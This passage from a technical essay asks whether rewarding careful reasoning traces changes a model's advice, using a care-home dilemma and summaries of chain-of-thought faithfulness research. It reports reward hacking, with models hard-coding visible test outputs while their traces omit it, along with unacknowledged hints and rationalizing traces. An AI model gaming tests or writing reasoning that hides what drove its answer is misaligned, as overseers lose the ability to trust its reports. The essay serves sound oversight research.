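Some of this drift may also be in a consistent direction. Training programs usually *clip* their updates, which limits how far one update can change a token's probability. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics model on rewards decided by coin flip. Its outputs became steadily more uniform with clipping and more varied without it. Clipping could therefore lead a model that already favors the care home to recommend it more often, for reasons unrelated to its traces.

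A more important exception is that the two steps share their parameters. The same network writes the trace and the recommendation, so an update that improves traces also changes what the model recommends after any given trace. If $g$ is the trace step's gradient and $\epsilon$ is the size of the update, then approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)\approx\epsilon\; g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)$$

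The product is positive if the parameter changes that make better traces more likely also make recommendation $a$ more likely, and negative if they make it less likely. The reward doesn't determine the sign. Training a model to write about the father's wishes might or might not lead it to give them more weight even after a trace that never mentions them. These side effects can be large. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude to imitate good advice to users, and this changed what Claude did when it faced dilemmas itself.

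### How far better traces can move the advice

If we ignore the side effects of shared parameters, the answer step stays fixed, and the recommendation can change only because the traces change. This limits how much it can change.

The limit uses *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a list of possibilities, it is

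$$d(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x|P(x)-Q(x)|$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Let $C$ and $A$ be the distributions of traces and answers before training, and $C'$ and $A'$ the distributions afterwards. Then

$$d(A,A')\le\delta\; d(C,C'),\qquad \delta=\max_{c,c'}\,d\big(\pi(\cdot\mid p,c),\,\pi(\cdot\mid p,c')\big)$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest effect that swapping one trace for another can have on the answer. The change in the answers is at most $\delta$ times the change in the traces. $\delta$ is called Dobrushin's coefficient, and Polyanskiy and Wu (2015) describe its properties in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*.

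Suppose there are only two kinds of trace, thin and thorough, and training raises the share of thorough ones from 20% to 95%. This moves the distribution of traces by a distance of 0.75. The table shows two models that respond differently to a thorough trace.

| How often the model recommends the care home | Weak effect | Strong effect |
|---|---|---|
| After a thin trace | 80% | 80% |
| After a thorough trace | 76% | 40% |
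| Overall, before training | 79.2% | 72% |
| Overall, after training | 76.2% | 42% |

Before training, the weak-effect model's overall rate is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 76% = 79.2%. Training lowers that rate by 0.75 × 4 = 3 points and the strong-effect model's rate by 0.75 × 40 = 30 points. Someone who sampled 100 recommendations before and after training would easily notice the 30-point fall but would probably miss the three-point one. More training wouldn't help the weak-effect model much, because its rate could fall by only four points even if every trace went from thin to thorough.

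In this example the change is as large as the bound allows, but with real traces the bound is usually loose. A trace that ends "so he should move" and one that ends "so he should stay" will probably lead to opposite recommendations, so $\delta$ is close to 1 and the bound permits almost any change.

Yet the recommendation may not change. Suppose the model always recommends whatever its trace concludes, and thin and thorough traces both favor the care home 80% of the time. After training, 95% of the traces are thorough, but the model still recommends the care home 80% of the time. This could happen under the *MOREBENCH* rubrics, which gave nearly equal scores to philosophers' arguments for opposite conclusions. An unchanged recommendation therefore doesn't prove that the model disregards its trace. The model may follow the trace's conclusion even if the considerations added by training don't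 affect that conclusion.

### Two routes from the question to the answer

A weak effect like the one in the table is possible because the model doesn't need the trace to get from the question to the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, distinguish two routes by which the prompt can influence the answer, through the trace or directly. The model can still read the prompt while it writes the recommendation. The daughter's message mentions an 84-year-old who lives alone and has fallen twice, and those facts may be enough to produce "care home" whatever the trace discusses.

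Jia and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful trace. A trace could fail any of them and still get full marks on a deliberation rubric.

| Condition | What it requires | How a trace for the daughter could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The trace is enough to predict the recommendation | It lists considerations on both sides and never decides between them |
| Completeness | Once the trace is known, the prompt adds nothing to the prediction | The daughter's exhaustion sways the recommendation, but the trace never mentions it |
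| Necessity | Changing the trace changes the recommendation | The trace argues for the care home, but the model would recommend it after any trace |

In information-theoretic terms, sufficiency means the uncertainty $H(A\mid C)$ about the answer given the trace is low. Completeness means $I(P;A\mid C)$, the information about the answer that the prompt adds to the trace, is close to zero. Necessity corresponds to causal importance, so it can't be determined from the text.

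Ordinary training can strengthen the direct route from prompt to answer, which bypasses the written reasoning. Jia and colleagues gave a 1-billion-parameter model arithmetic problems that included a professor's guess at the answer, which was right 75% of the time. They rewarded only correct answers. As training went on, the model followed wrong guesses more often, but it seldom mentioned the guesses in its written reasoning.

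In another experiment, models had to repair faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. Many learned to write programs that looked up the expected output for each visible test. In one published case, the trace contains only general reasoning about unusual inputs, with no mention of the lookup table. A rubric for careful debugging might well reward that trace.

These experiments used outcome rewards, so they don't show what a deliberation reward would do. But even if the trace were also scored, a model could write a better trace and still base its recommendation directly on the prompt rather than on the trace.

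### Reasoning that remains after it stops helping

Training can also leave useless reasoning in a trace when nobody has rewarded the reasoning at all, because a reward for the answer reinforces the whole output. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026), which examines the training method DeepSeek used, makes this precise by splitting the probability of success into two parts:

$$p_q=p_r+(1-p_r)\,p_g$$

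The paper defines $p_r$ as the probability of succeeding through reasoning and $p_g$ as the probability of succeeding some other way when reasoning fails. Suppose a developer had an answer key for the care-home question, which has two options. If the model reasons its way to the right option 20% of the time and guesses otherwise, it succeeds 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of the time. In two thirds of the rewarded outputs, the reasoning didn't produce the answer.

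A sentence can also begin as a useful step and lose its function. Early in training, writing "the new tablet might be causing the falls" might lead the model to recommend a medication review, which earns a reward. Later the model may learn to recommend the review as soon as a prompt mentions repeated falls. The sentence then no longer affects the recommendation, but the model keeps writing it. AI safety researchers call this *vestigial reasoning*, by analogy with organs that a species keeps after they lose their use.

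The gradient shows why such a sentence can persist. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) split it into the same two terms as above, but for a reward on the answer alone. In their version, the term for the trace step weights each trace by the average reward of the answers that follow it. If the answer no longer depends on the trace, this average is the same for every trace and the term is zero. Training then doesn't push the model to keep or remove the sentence about the tablet. Shen and colleagues call such a trace a "decorative byproduct".

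More generally, Sullivan and Koller (2026) prove in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* that rewarding only correct answers lets the wording of traces drift arbitrarily far from ordinary language. A penalty on length would encourage the removal of sentences that don't affect the answer. A deliberation rubric instead rewards the sentence about the tablet whether or not it affects the advice.

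Experiments support parts of this account. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) found that models could solve many of the test puzzles without writing any reasoning, so training could raise accuracy without shaping the written reasoning. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tested a model every 50 training iterations on tasks such as mathematics and programming. The model's answers became more accurate, but its written reasoning was less often correct and complete. However, reasoning was marked down for skipped steps, so the model may have been omitting steps it no longer needed rather than keeping useless ones.

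Text that looks useless may also affect the answer. *VERS* (2026) stopped a model once it had given the same answer at four checks in a row, typically after about 540 tokens of thinking. Across 387 questions, returning that answer immediately lowered accuracy by 13.7 percentage points. Ending the thinking there but letting the model write out a final response lowered it by 3.9 points, and by 7.1 points on questions where the settled answer was wrong. So some of the later text was correcting mistakes. Sullivan and Koller also cite a study in which deleting passages that people found nonsensical made the model perform considerably worse. Nobody can identify vestigial reasoning just by reading it, so researchers alter the trace and measure how the answers change.

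### Rewarding the recommendation as well

A developer might try to solve the problem by scoring both parts. Let $S(a)$ be a score for the recommendation, $\lambda$ its weight, and $Q(c)$ the average recommendation score after trace $c$. Combining the two rewards gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(c)+\lambda Q(c))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid p)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[S(a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid p,c)\big]$$

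The answer step now has its own gradient, so training can change the recommendation directly. Traces that tend to lead to high-scoring recommendations also receive more reward, but this extra incentive is only as strong as the trace's effect on the recommendation.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 1, and the recommendation scores 0 if it is the care home and 1 if it is anything else. In the weak-effect model, $Q$ is 0.20 after a thin trace and 0.24 after a thorough one. If the rubric score is 0.3 for thin traces and 0.9 for thorough ones, being thorough raises the rubric score by 0.6 but the expected recommendation score by only 0.04. In the strong-effect model, being thorough raises the expected recommendation score by 0.40.

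The weak-effect model can thus learn to write thorough traces and, separately, to stop recommending the care home. Both scores rise, so rewarding deliberation appears to have worked even if the traces contributed almost nothing. Comparing the model with one trained on the recommendation score alone would help reveal this.

The recommendation score can also stop affecting how outputs compare. *EFRame* (2025) points out that when all the sampled answers to a question are right, or all are wrong, only the secondary rewards distinguish the outputs. If a model recommends the care home 95% of the time, all 16 samples will recommend it in about 44% of groups. In those groups, training favors outputs based on the rubric alone. Dividing by the standard deviation then turns even small differences in coverage into advantages of the usual size.

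Rewarding the recommendation may also make the reasoning more one-sided. In an example from Shen and colleagues, a model completes a sentence that says Mary works in a hospital with patients and other medical staff and ends "Mary is a". Their untrained model was more likely to choose "nurse" than "doctor", though both fit. If the reward depends on matching "nurse", training favors a trace that presents "nurse" as the only possibility. Likewise, if the scored answer is the care home, a model that already tends to recommend it could learn to write traces in which no other option seems reasonable.

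### Why a changed recommendation may be no better

The strong-effect model's 30-point fall shows that thorough traces influence its advice, but the trace score does not depend on whether this father should move.

Suppose two families send similar messages. One father would do well at home with carers, while the other has advanced dementia and has twice left the gas on. In both cases, the model recommends a care home after 40% of thorough traces and 80% of other traces. If training raises the share of thorough traces from 20% to 95%, the first family gets the right recommendation 58% of the time instead of 28%, but the second gets it 42% of the time instead of 72%. The average across the two families is 50% both before and after training.

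This could easily happen if the model has learned to associate careful reasoning with one kind of conclusion. People who write about an old person's dignity probably argue more often for staying at home. A model trained to discuss dignity in every trace might then recommend it more often to everyone, including the man who leaves the gas on.

The advice improves only if thorough traces affect the two cases differently. Suppose they still lower the care-home rate from 80% to 40% for the first father but raise it from 80% to 90% for the second. Training then raises the second family's chance of getting the right recommendation from 82% to 89.5%, and the average for the two families from 55% to about 74%. The overall care-home rate falls less than it did when both fathers' rates dropped, even though the advice is much better.

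A model can openly show in its trace where its answer came from and still give a bad answer. Jia and colleagues also tried training methods that strengthen the route through the trace. In the programming experiment, several of these methods made models much more likely to write the lookup table in their traces, but the programs still passed only about 32% of the hidden tests, roughly the same as after ordinary training.

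## How much does a model's written reasoning determine its answer?

How much a model's written reasoning determines its answer depends on the model and on how hard the question is for it. When a model could have answered correctly without writing anything, it often reaches its answer early in the reasoning trace, and damaging the trace seldom changes that answer. On harder questions, the answer more often develops as the model writes. Almost all the evidence comes from questions with a short list of possible answers, so it is less clear whether the same pattern holds when someone asks for advice.

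### Four kinds of test

Researchers test how much a trace determines the answer by cutting the trace short, removing or corrupting a step, planting a hint in the question, or predicting the answer from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads and writes. A *probe* is a small program trained to make such predictions. The table shows how each test applies to the example of the daughter deciding about her father's care.

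| Test | On the daughter's question | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the trace short | Stop the trace after the third paragraph and make the model recommend something at once | How much of the trace the recommendation needed | Whether a model interrupted so abruptly answers as it normally would |
| Removing or corrupting a step | Write that a doctor has ruled out the tablet, and let the model continue | Whether the recommendation depends on that step | Steps that back each other up, since removing any one of them changes nothing |
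| Planting a hint | Add that a friend who is a nurse favors the care home, and check whether the trace mentions her | Whether the trace omits something that swayed the recommendation | Whether the reasons it does mention had any effect |
| Reading the activations | Train a probe to predict the recommendation before the trace reaches a conclusion | Whether the activations already carry information about the recommendation | Whether the model uses that information |

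The tests can give different results for the same trace. A trace that mentions the nurse passes the hint test, even if the model would have recommended the care home whatever the trace said.

### The hint studies

Much of the early work relied on hints. As Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026), Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that prompt features such as a supposed expert's suggestion changed models' answers without appearing in their explanations. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut and corrupted models' written reasoning and found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks. In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues gave two reasoning models six types of hint. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

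Young repeated the test on 12 open models and got rates from 39.7% to 89.9%, so the low figures don't hold for reasoning models in general. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but in only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean models suppress the acknowledgment when they answer, though short answers also have less room to mention anything.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints. They asked whether one thing was larger, later or longer than another, then repeated the question with the two things swapped. In one case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered yes to both versions of a question about two films almost every time, and its traces gave different release dates to support each answer. The researchers counted 16.3% of question pairs as unfaithful for that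 model without extended thinking, 3.2% with a small amount of extended thinking, and 5.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

They think the models usually settled on yes or no first and then found facts to support that answer. But they allow that the wording of a question may change which facts a model recalls, and that those facts then determine the answer. If so, the written reasoning would be shaping the answer as intended, but using bad information.

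### Answers that settle before the trace reveals them

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to find out when a model's answer becomes fixed. They studied two large open models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The easier set, MMLU-Redux, mostly requires recalling facts. The harder set, GPQA-Diamond, has graduate-level science questions that take several steps to solve.

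At many points in each trace, the researchers predicted the model's final answer in three ways. They applied a probe to the activations up to that point. In *forced answering*, they cut the trace off and made the model pick an option immediately. They also used another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as a monitor to predict which option the model would choose from only the text so far. The monitor could decline to predict if the text didn't yet favor any option.

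If the probe and the forced answers are right long before the monitor is, the model has an answer that its trace doesn't yet reveal. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning *performative*. On the easy questions, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor became accurate only later. On the hard questions, all three started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

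To measure this, they calculated how quickly the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose along the trace, and took the difference between the two rates. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on the easy questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. A difference of 0.012 means that the probe and the monitor improved at nearly the same rate, though one could still have been more accurate than the other. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227, so by this measure a fair amount of its reasoning was performative even on hard questions.

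One of the easy questions asks what the term "New World Order" meant. From the first step, the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer with over 90% confidence. Yet the trace starts with an attempt to recall the term, then goes through all four options three times.

The monitor's instructions probably add to the gap because they classed a survey of the options as neutral. An adviser who leaned towards the care home but went through the alternatives before saying so would look performative too. There is better evidence that the reasoning was performative, because the later text made little difference to accuracy. When the researchers stopped traces on the easy questions once the probe was 95% confident, they kept 97% of the accuracy and saved 68% of the text.

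Traces also contain apparent changes of mind, where the model backtracks, reconsiders or has a sudden realization. These were less common when the model was sure of its answer throughout, which suggests they are not only for show. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces on easy questions, the probe's estimate of the model's confidence never fell below 90%. Changes of mind made up 2.0% of the steps in those traces and 4.5% in the others.

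The rates Boppana and colleagues report support a weaker link between written changes of mind and real shifts in belief than they conclude. They write in their abstract that changes of mind occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts, but these were about twice as common when the model was less certain and still appeared when its answer never moved. Their timing was also inconsistent. They tended to follow a shift in the probe's prediction in some tests and precede it in others, and the pattern changed with the size of the window the researchers used. Rewarding written changes of mind could easily weaken the link further, because a model can add "wait" to its reasoning when its answer is already settled.

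Probes may pick up the next word a model is about to write instead of its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. Just before a trace named a wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 96.6% of the time. A second probe, trained on the same activations to predict the final answer, was right 22.1% of the time, barely better than guessing (18.6%). But in another model working on MMLU questions, the final answer was much easier to decode than the next answer mentioned. This weakness therefore probably doesn't explain the result in *Reasoning Theater*, which used the same family of questions and found a similar pattern with forced answers.

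### What happens before and after the answer settles

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off reasoning traces after each sentence. They used three open models on mathematics, logic and science questions, and kept only the traces in which reasoning had made a difference. In most of these, a single sentence took the model from having no firm answer to its final answer. Google's Gemma 4 often reached this point after 13% to 23% of the text, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. The timing depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the questions.

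After that sentence, gpt-oss-20b often went on hedging and rechecking, with almost no effect on the answer. When the researchers altered a fifth of the numbers in the later text, the answer stayed the same in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered a fifth of the numbers in the earlier text. The comparison is a little uneven, because when the later text was altered, the model could still read the intact reasoning that had led to the answer. Later text can sometimes matter, since stopping early reduced accuracy in *VERS*.

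The text a model writes before its answer settles does seem to affect that answer. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid with a key and a locked door, and forced it to choose a move at many points in each reasoning trace. On average, its preferred move changed six times before settling, typically about halfway through the trace. When the researchers inserted part of a trace from a different decision, the model's choice followed the inserted text instead of staying with the original move.

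### Decisions that a probe can read before the reasoning starts

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (*Therefore I am. I Think*, 2026) tested whether a model has already made a decision before it writes the first word of its trace. They gave two small reasoning models (Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B) requests along with descriptions of software tools, such as a weather lookup. The model had to decide whether to use a tool, and a simple probe read its activations just before it started to reason.

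The probe's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case in which the model uses a tool above one in which it doesn't. Guessing would score 0.5. The probe scored above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four combinations. The decision it read at this point matched the one it read at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

However, being able to predict a decision from the activations doesn't mean the model has already made it. The activations might encode that none of the tools fits the request, and the model might then use that fact in its reasoning to reach a conclusion. In the remaining cases, up to a fifth of the total, the reasoning may have changed the decision.

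To test whether the early signal influences the decision, the researchers used *steering*. They averaged the activations that preceded tool use, subtracted the average of those that preceded other responses, and added a multiple of the difference to the model's activations. According to the abstract, this flipped 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and benchmark. In the detailed results, the range for the strongest steering is 11% to 79%. Steering in an unrelated direction flipped no decisions.

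The traces often rationalized the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control, the unsteered Qwen model wrote that it couldn't play music. After steering, it wrote that the user must want the volume control, and set the volume to 100. Two judge models agreed on how to classify 58 of the cases on that benchmark in which steering switched Qwen to using a tool. In 53 of them, the trace contained invented facts or user intentions that supported the switch. A judge with a checklist could well give such a trace credit for considering the user's aims and the available options.

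However, the steering experiment doesn't isolate a decision made before the reasoning. The researchers derived the steering direction from activations from before the reasoning began, but applied it throughout the model's writing. Steering could therefore have changed the reasoning, which could have changed the decision. One of their comparisons suggests this. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, the strongest steering towards tool use flipped 29% of decisions on the first benchmark, compared with 62% with reasoning on. If the reasoning only justified a decision already made, removing it shouldn't have halved the effect.

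### Harder questions and corrupted steps

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, measured how the role of the trace changes with difficulty. They took traces that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. The table shows how often the model then reached a wrong answer.

| Model | School mathematics | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
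|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

Gemma's accuracy without corruption fell from 86.5% to 74.8% to 57.9% across the three columns, so the inserted errors carried through to its answers more often on the tasks it found harder. The type of corruption hardly explains this trend. The mathematics traces had altered numbers and the others had false statements, but false statements in school mathematics led Gemma to a wrong answer only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in a harder arithmetic task did so 64.5% of the time.

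The DeepSeek model, the only one of the three trained specifically for reasoning, mostly recovered from the errors, even on tasks it found difficult. Many of the models people now ask for advice have had similar training, so its row may be more relevant than the others, although the model is very small.

A model that recovers from an error may have ignored its trace, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it, which would mean it was using the text. Jia and Mu couldn't reliably separate these two cases. Among the continuations that avoided a wrong answer, the share that the judge labeled as ignoring the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%, depending on how they worded its instructions. Their estimate of how often errors carried through on hard reasoning may also be too high. In a random sample, human annotators put the rate at 24%, compared with 44% from the automatic labels, though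 24% was still higher than the rate on the other tasks.

### Asking for more justification

A model might rely more on its reasoning steps if it explains why each one matters. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested this by having DeepSeek-V3.2 label 100 short reviews as positive or negative. One prompt asked for ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other also asked the model to explain why each step was necessary and what would change without it. The researchers then removed one step at a time and counted a step as *necessary* if the label changed.

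Asking for justification increased the average number of steps from 12.3 to 17.6, but the share of necessary steps only rose from 14.1% to 15.4%. That difference is too small to mean much, because the share under the ordinary prompt varied from 10.8% to 14.1% across the paper's runs. Even if the increase is real, each response gained only about one necessary step, from 1.7 to 2.7, along with about four unnecessary ones.

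This result comes from one model on an easy task, and training might achieve more than a prompt. Still, the prompt asked for much the same thing as a rubric criterion that requires a response to explain why each consideration matters. The model gave the explanations, but its answer did not depend on them much more.

The same test gave very different results across models. On the reviews, removing a step changed the answer 0.1% of the time for GPT-5.4 and 88.3% of the time for OpenAI's o4-mini. A model can also need to reason in writing without needing any particular step. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of school mathematics problems when it had to answer directly and 96% when it could reason first, yet removing a single step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time.

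Basu and Chakraborty describe GPT-5.4's reasoning on the reviews as decoration. But removing single steps can't distinguish a model that ignores its reasons from one that has several good ones. If either of two steps would settle the answer alone, removing just one of them never changes it, and the share of necessary steps is zero. Basu and Chakraborty reply that such redundancy could produce a figure of 0.1% only if there were at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer, which they consider absurd, but this example shows that two are enough.

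### Similar reasoning, opposite answers

*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) compared the reasoning that models wrote for opposite answers. Eight models answered factual questions after seeing a document with a false answer. One prompt presented the document as a source the user had found, and another told the model to rely on its own knowledge. In 71 cases, the same model accepted the false answer under one prompt and rejected it under the other.

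The two pieces of reasoning had an average similarity of 0.784 in these cases, compared with 0.817 when the model gave the same answer twice and 0.140 for unrelated questions. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was asked for the occupation of Tsutomu Seki, a Japanese astronomer whom the document called a politician. Both times it wrote that he had discovered a comet and taught the guitar. In one response it then said the document might be about a politician of the same name, and in the other it rejected the document.

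Two texts about the same person will overlap, and a single clause can contain the reason they reach different answers. Each model was also tested on only a small number of cases, and GPT-4o's reasoning did change noticeably when its answer changed. But a rubric that mostly rewards naming considerations would give both of Claude's responses about the same score. In the care-home case, two traces could discuss the falls, the dog and the daughter's job in nearly the same words, then make opposite recommendations because of one sentence about whose wishes come first.

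### Does it matter if the answer comes early?

An early answer can be a good one. A district nurse who has seen many similar falls may know within a minute what the family should do, and spend the rest of the visit explaining it. The models in *Reasoning Theater* kept nearly all of their accuracy when they stopped early. Changing an answer doesn't always help, as Okcu and colleagues point out about the grid experiment, where switching to a different move could improve or worsen the decision.

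Early confidence seems to be a warning sign. *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) found on four benchmarks that traces were more likely to contain flaws when the model was confident from the start. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) found the same early confidence in models taking a shortcut. But flawed reasoning can accompany a right answer, and a settled answer can be right or wrong. *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026) found that the level of agreement between a model's activations across repeated runs didn't distinguish right conclusions from wrong ones.

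A step that doesn't affect the model's answer can also be useful to the reader. Suppose a model would recommend a month's trial stay with or without its remark about the blood-pressure tablet. The daughter might still read the remark, ring the doctor, and discover why her father keeps falling. She can only do this if she sees the remark, which is a reason to reward useful information in the final response rather than in a hidden trace. The remark could also mislead her about why the model recommended the stay. If she thinks the stay was meant to allow time for a change of tablet, she may cancel it when the doctor rules out the tablet as the cause, although the model would have recommended the stay anyway.

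### Is advice more like the easy questions or the hard ones?

Advice resembles the easy questions in that a model can produce a recommendation without reasoning. It usually can't guess the answer to a long calculation, but it can always suggest a care home, and it has probably seen thousands of texts about ageing parents. Larger models may be especially quick to settle on a recommendation. On the easy questions in *Reasoning Theater*, probes could generally read the answer earlier in larger models than in smaller ones.

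But advice involves conflicting considerations, which makes it more like the hard questions. Basu and Chakraborty wrote film reviews with mixed signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models whose steps had mostly been unnecessary, 28% to 35% of the steps were necessary on these reviews, compared with 3% to 18% on reviews with a single signal. Most steps were still unnecessary, and a film review is much simpler than a family's decision. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) adds some evidence from moral dilemmas, where reasoning moved models' recommendations towards honesty.

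Everyday judgment may fall in between. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) studied commonsense and analytical questions, on which written reasoning often improves accuracy only slightly. When reasoning models changed their initial answer, they were more likely to be correcting a mistake.

The tests are hard to apply to advice because most of them need a fixed list of answers. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) defines the moment of commitment for such a list and explicitly excludes open-ended deliberation. If an experimenter makes the model choose between "care home" and "stay at home" halfway through its trace, the result can't show whether the rest of the trace would have produced a third option, such as a flat with a warden. Finding an option the user hadn't thought of may be one of the main benefits of deliberating.

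"Difficulty" also needs a different definition. Jia and Mu measured it by how often a model gets the answer wrong, which nobody can calculate for the daughter's question. A developer could instead ask the model for its recommendation 100 times without reasoning. If the replies are evenly split, the question is hard for the model, and its trace has a good chance of determining the recommendation. If 95 of them favor the care home, the question is easy for the model, and the trace will probably change little.

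By that measure, common requests for advice probably resemble the easy questions more than their subject matter suggests. A model may have a strong default answer to a question that ought to be hard to decide, like whether this father should move. Rewarding deliberation would be most valuable on such questions, but it would change the recommendation least.

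## Do moral recommendations follow from the reasons given for them?

Models' moral recommendations usually agree with the reasons written beside them, but this agreement doesn't show that the reasons produced the recommendations. Moral advice can go wrong in three ways, and each needs its own test.

| Failure | In the daughter's case | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons don't cause the choice | The trace argues that the father's wishes should decide, but the model would recommend staying at home after any trace | Change the reasons and see whether the recommendation changes |
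| The reasons cause a bad choice | The trace assumes that falls always get worse, so the model recommends the care home | Correct the bad reason and see whether the recommendation improves |
| The model doesn't act on a sound judgment | The trace concludes that the father can decide for himself and that his choice should stand, but the model recommends the care home | Compare the trace's conclusion with the recommendation |

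Most studies of moral reasoning in models compare the models' reasons with their choices but don't alter the reasons. These studies can find contradictions, but they reveal much less about what causes the choices.

### Do the reasons fit the choice?

In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a model's explanation contradicted its answer. They gave 14 models 27 variants of the trolley problem, which asks whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, often at some cost. The models answered each variant under ten instructions. Nine of the instructions named an ethical outlook, such as utilitarianism, which judges actions by their total benefit, or deontology, which judges them by moral duties.

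When the instructions named no moral theory, 8% of the explanations contradicted the answer. The rate was 5% under utilitarianism and 14% under deontology. The paper attributes the higher rate under deontology to high-stakes dilemmas, in which models had a rule against harming innocent people but chose based on the consequences.

The reasons fit the choice more than nine times out of ten in most conditions. But the models were required to answer before explaining, so the explanation can't have caused the answer. Some of the models could reason before answering, but the researchers compared the answer only with the explanation that followed it.

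### Sounding principled

Models also tend to justify their choices in the language of rights and universal principles. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured this using psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. The stages classify the kind of reason a person gives and fall into three levels. The examples in the table are invented.

| Level | Example of a reason | Share of models' responses | Typical share for people |
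|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest (Stages 1–2) | "You'll get the blame if he falls" | 1% | 15% |
| Social expectations and rules (Stages 3–4) | "A good daughter looks after her father" | 13% | 65% |
| Abstract principles (Stages 5–6) | "He has a right to decide how he lives" | 86% | 20% |

The researchers gave 13 models six dilemmas. In one, a man considers stealing a drug that could save his wife. In another, a doctor must decide whether to tell the truth. Each model answered every dilemma three times with each of three prompts, and a judge model assigned a stage to each response. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no statistically significant difference to the stage.

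Kasat and colleagues hypothesize that these results reflect *moral ventriloquism*, meaning that training models to behave acceptably teaches them the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that precedes it in people. Their data don't establish this.

Kasat and colleagues' comparison with people is weak evidence, because a model can reason well without having developed in stages. A moral philosopher would probably also score at Stage 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas. The researchers acknowledge that Kohlberg's highest stages resemble what developers train models to write, so a high score may reflect only that similarity.

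They also take the narrow range of average stages, from 5.28 to 5.61 across the six dilemmas, as a sign that models don't respond to the particular problem. But the models' choices did vary with the problem, so the models were responding to something in the dilemmas that the stage scores didn't capture. Nearly all the responses broke the relevant rule in the dilemmas about a trolley, stolen food and a broken promise, and nearly all followed it in the one about the doctor.

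The most relevant evidence is what the paper calls *moral decoupling*. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, gave high-stage reasons for choices that the paper associates with lower stages. However, a stage describes how abstract an argument is, not which option it supports, and the paper treats breaking a rule as the principled choice. If a model argues that a patient has a right to the truth, and therefore chooses to follow the rule that doctors should tell it, that could count as decoupling even though the choice follows directly from the reason.

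One of the paper's comparisons points the other way. Kasat and colleagues report that a Qwen model trained for programming, which presumably had less moral training, scored lower than its general-purpose relatives. Its average stage of 5.33 was lower than those of two larger Qwen models, but higher than the 5.00 of the general-purpose model closest to it in size. A better test would compare the same model before and after the training that supposedly teaches it this language.

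The study shows that principled language is a poor basis for a reward. If most responses already appeal to rights or dignity whatever they recommend, rewarding such appeals won't favor good advice over bad.

### From responsibility to treatment

In *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026) asked models for a series of judgments leading up to a decision about two patients who need the same kidney. Patient B has a history of heavy drinking, drug use, smoking or poor diet that may have contributed to the illness, and Patient A does not. An earlier study had asked people the same questions. The researchers tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended thinking.

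| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Is B responsible for the behavior? (1–5) | 4.42 | 4.43 |
| Is B responsible for the disease? (1–5) | 3.94 | 3.76 |
| Is B responsible for being denied the kidney? (1–5) | 3.56 | 3.37 |
| Is it B's own fault for not getting the kidney? (1–7) | 4.84 | 2.90 |
| Is it unfair to decide by B's behavior? (1–7) | 3.90 | 5.61 |
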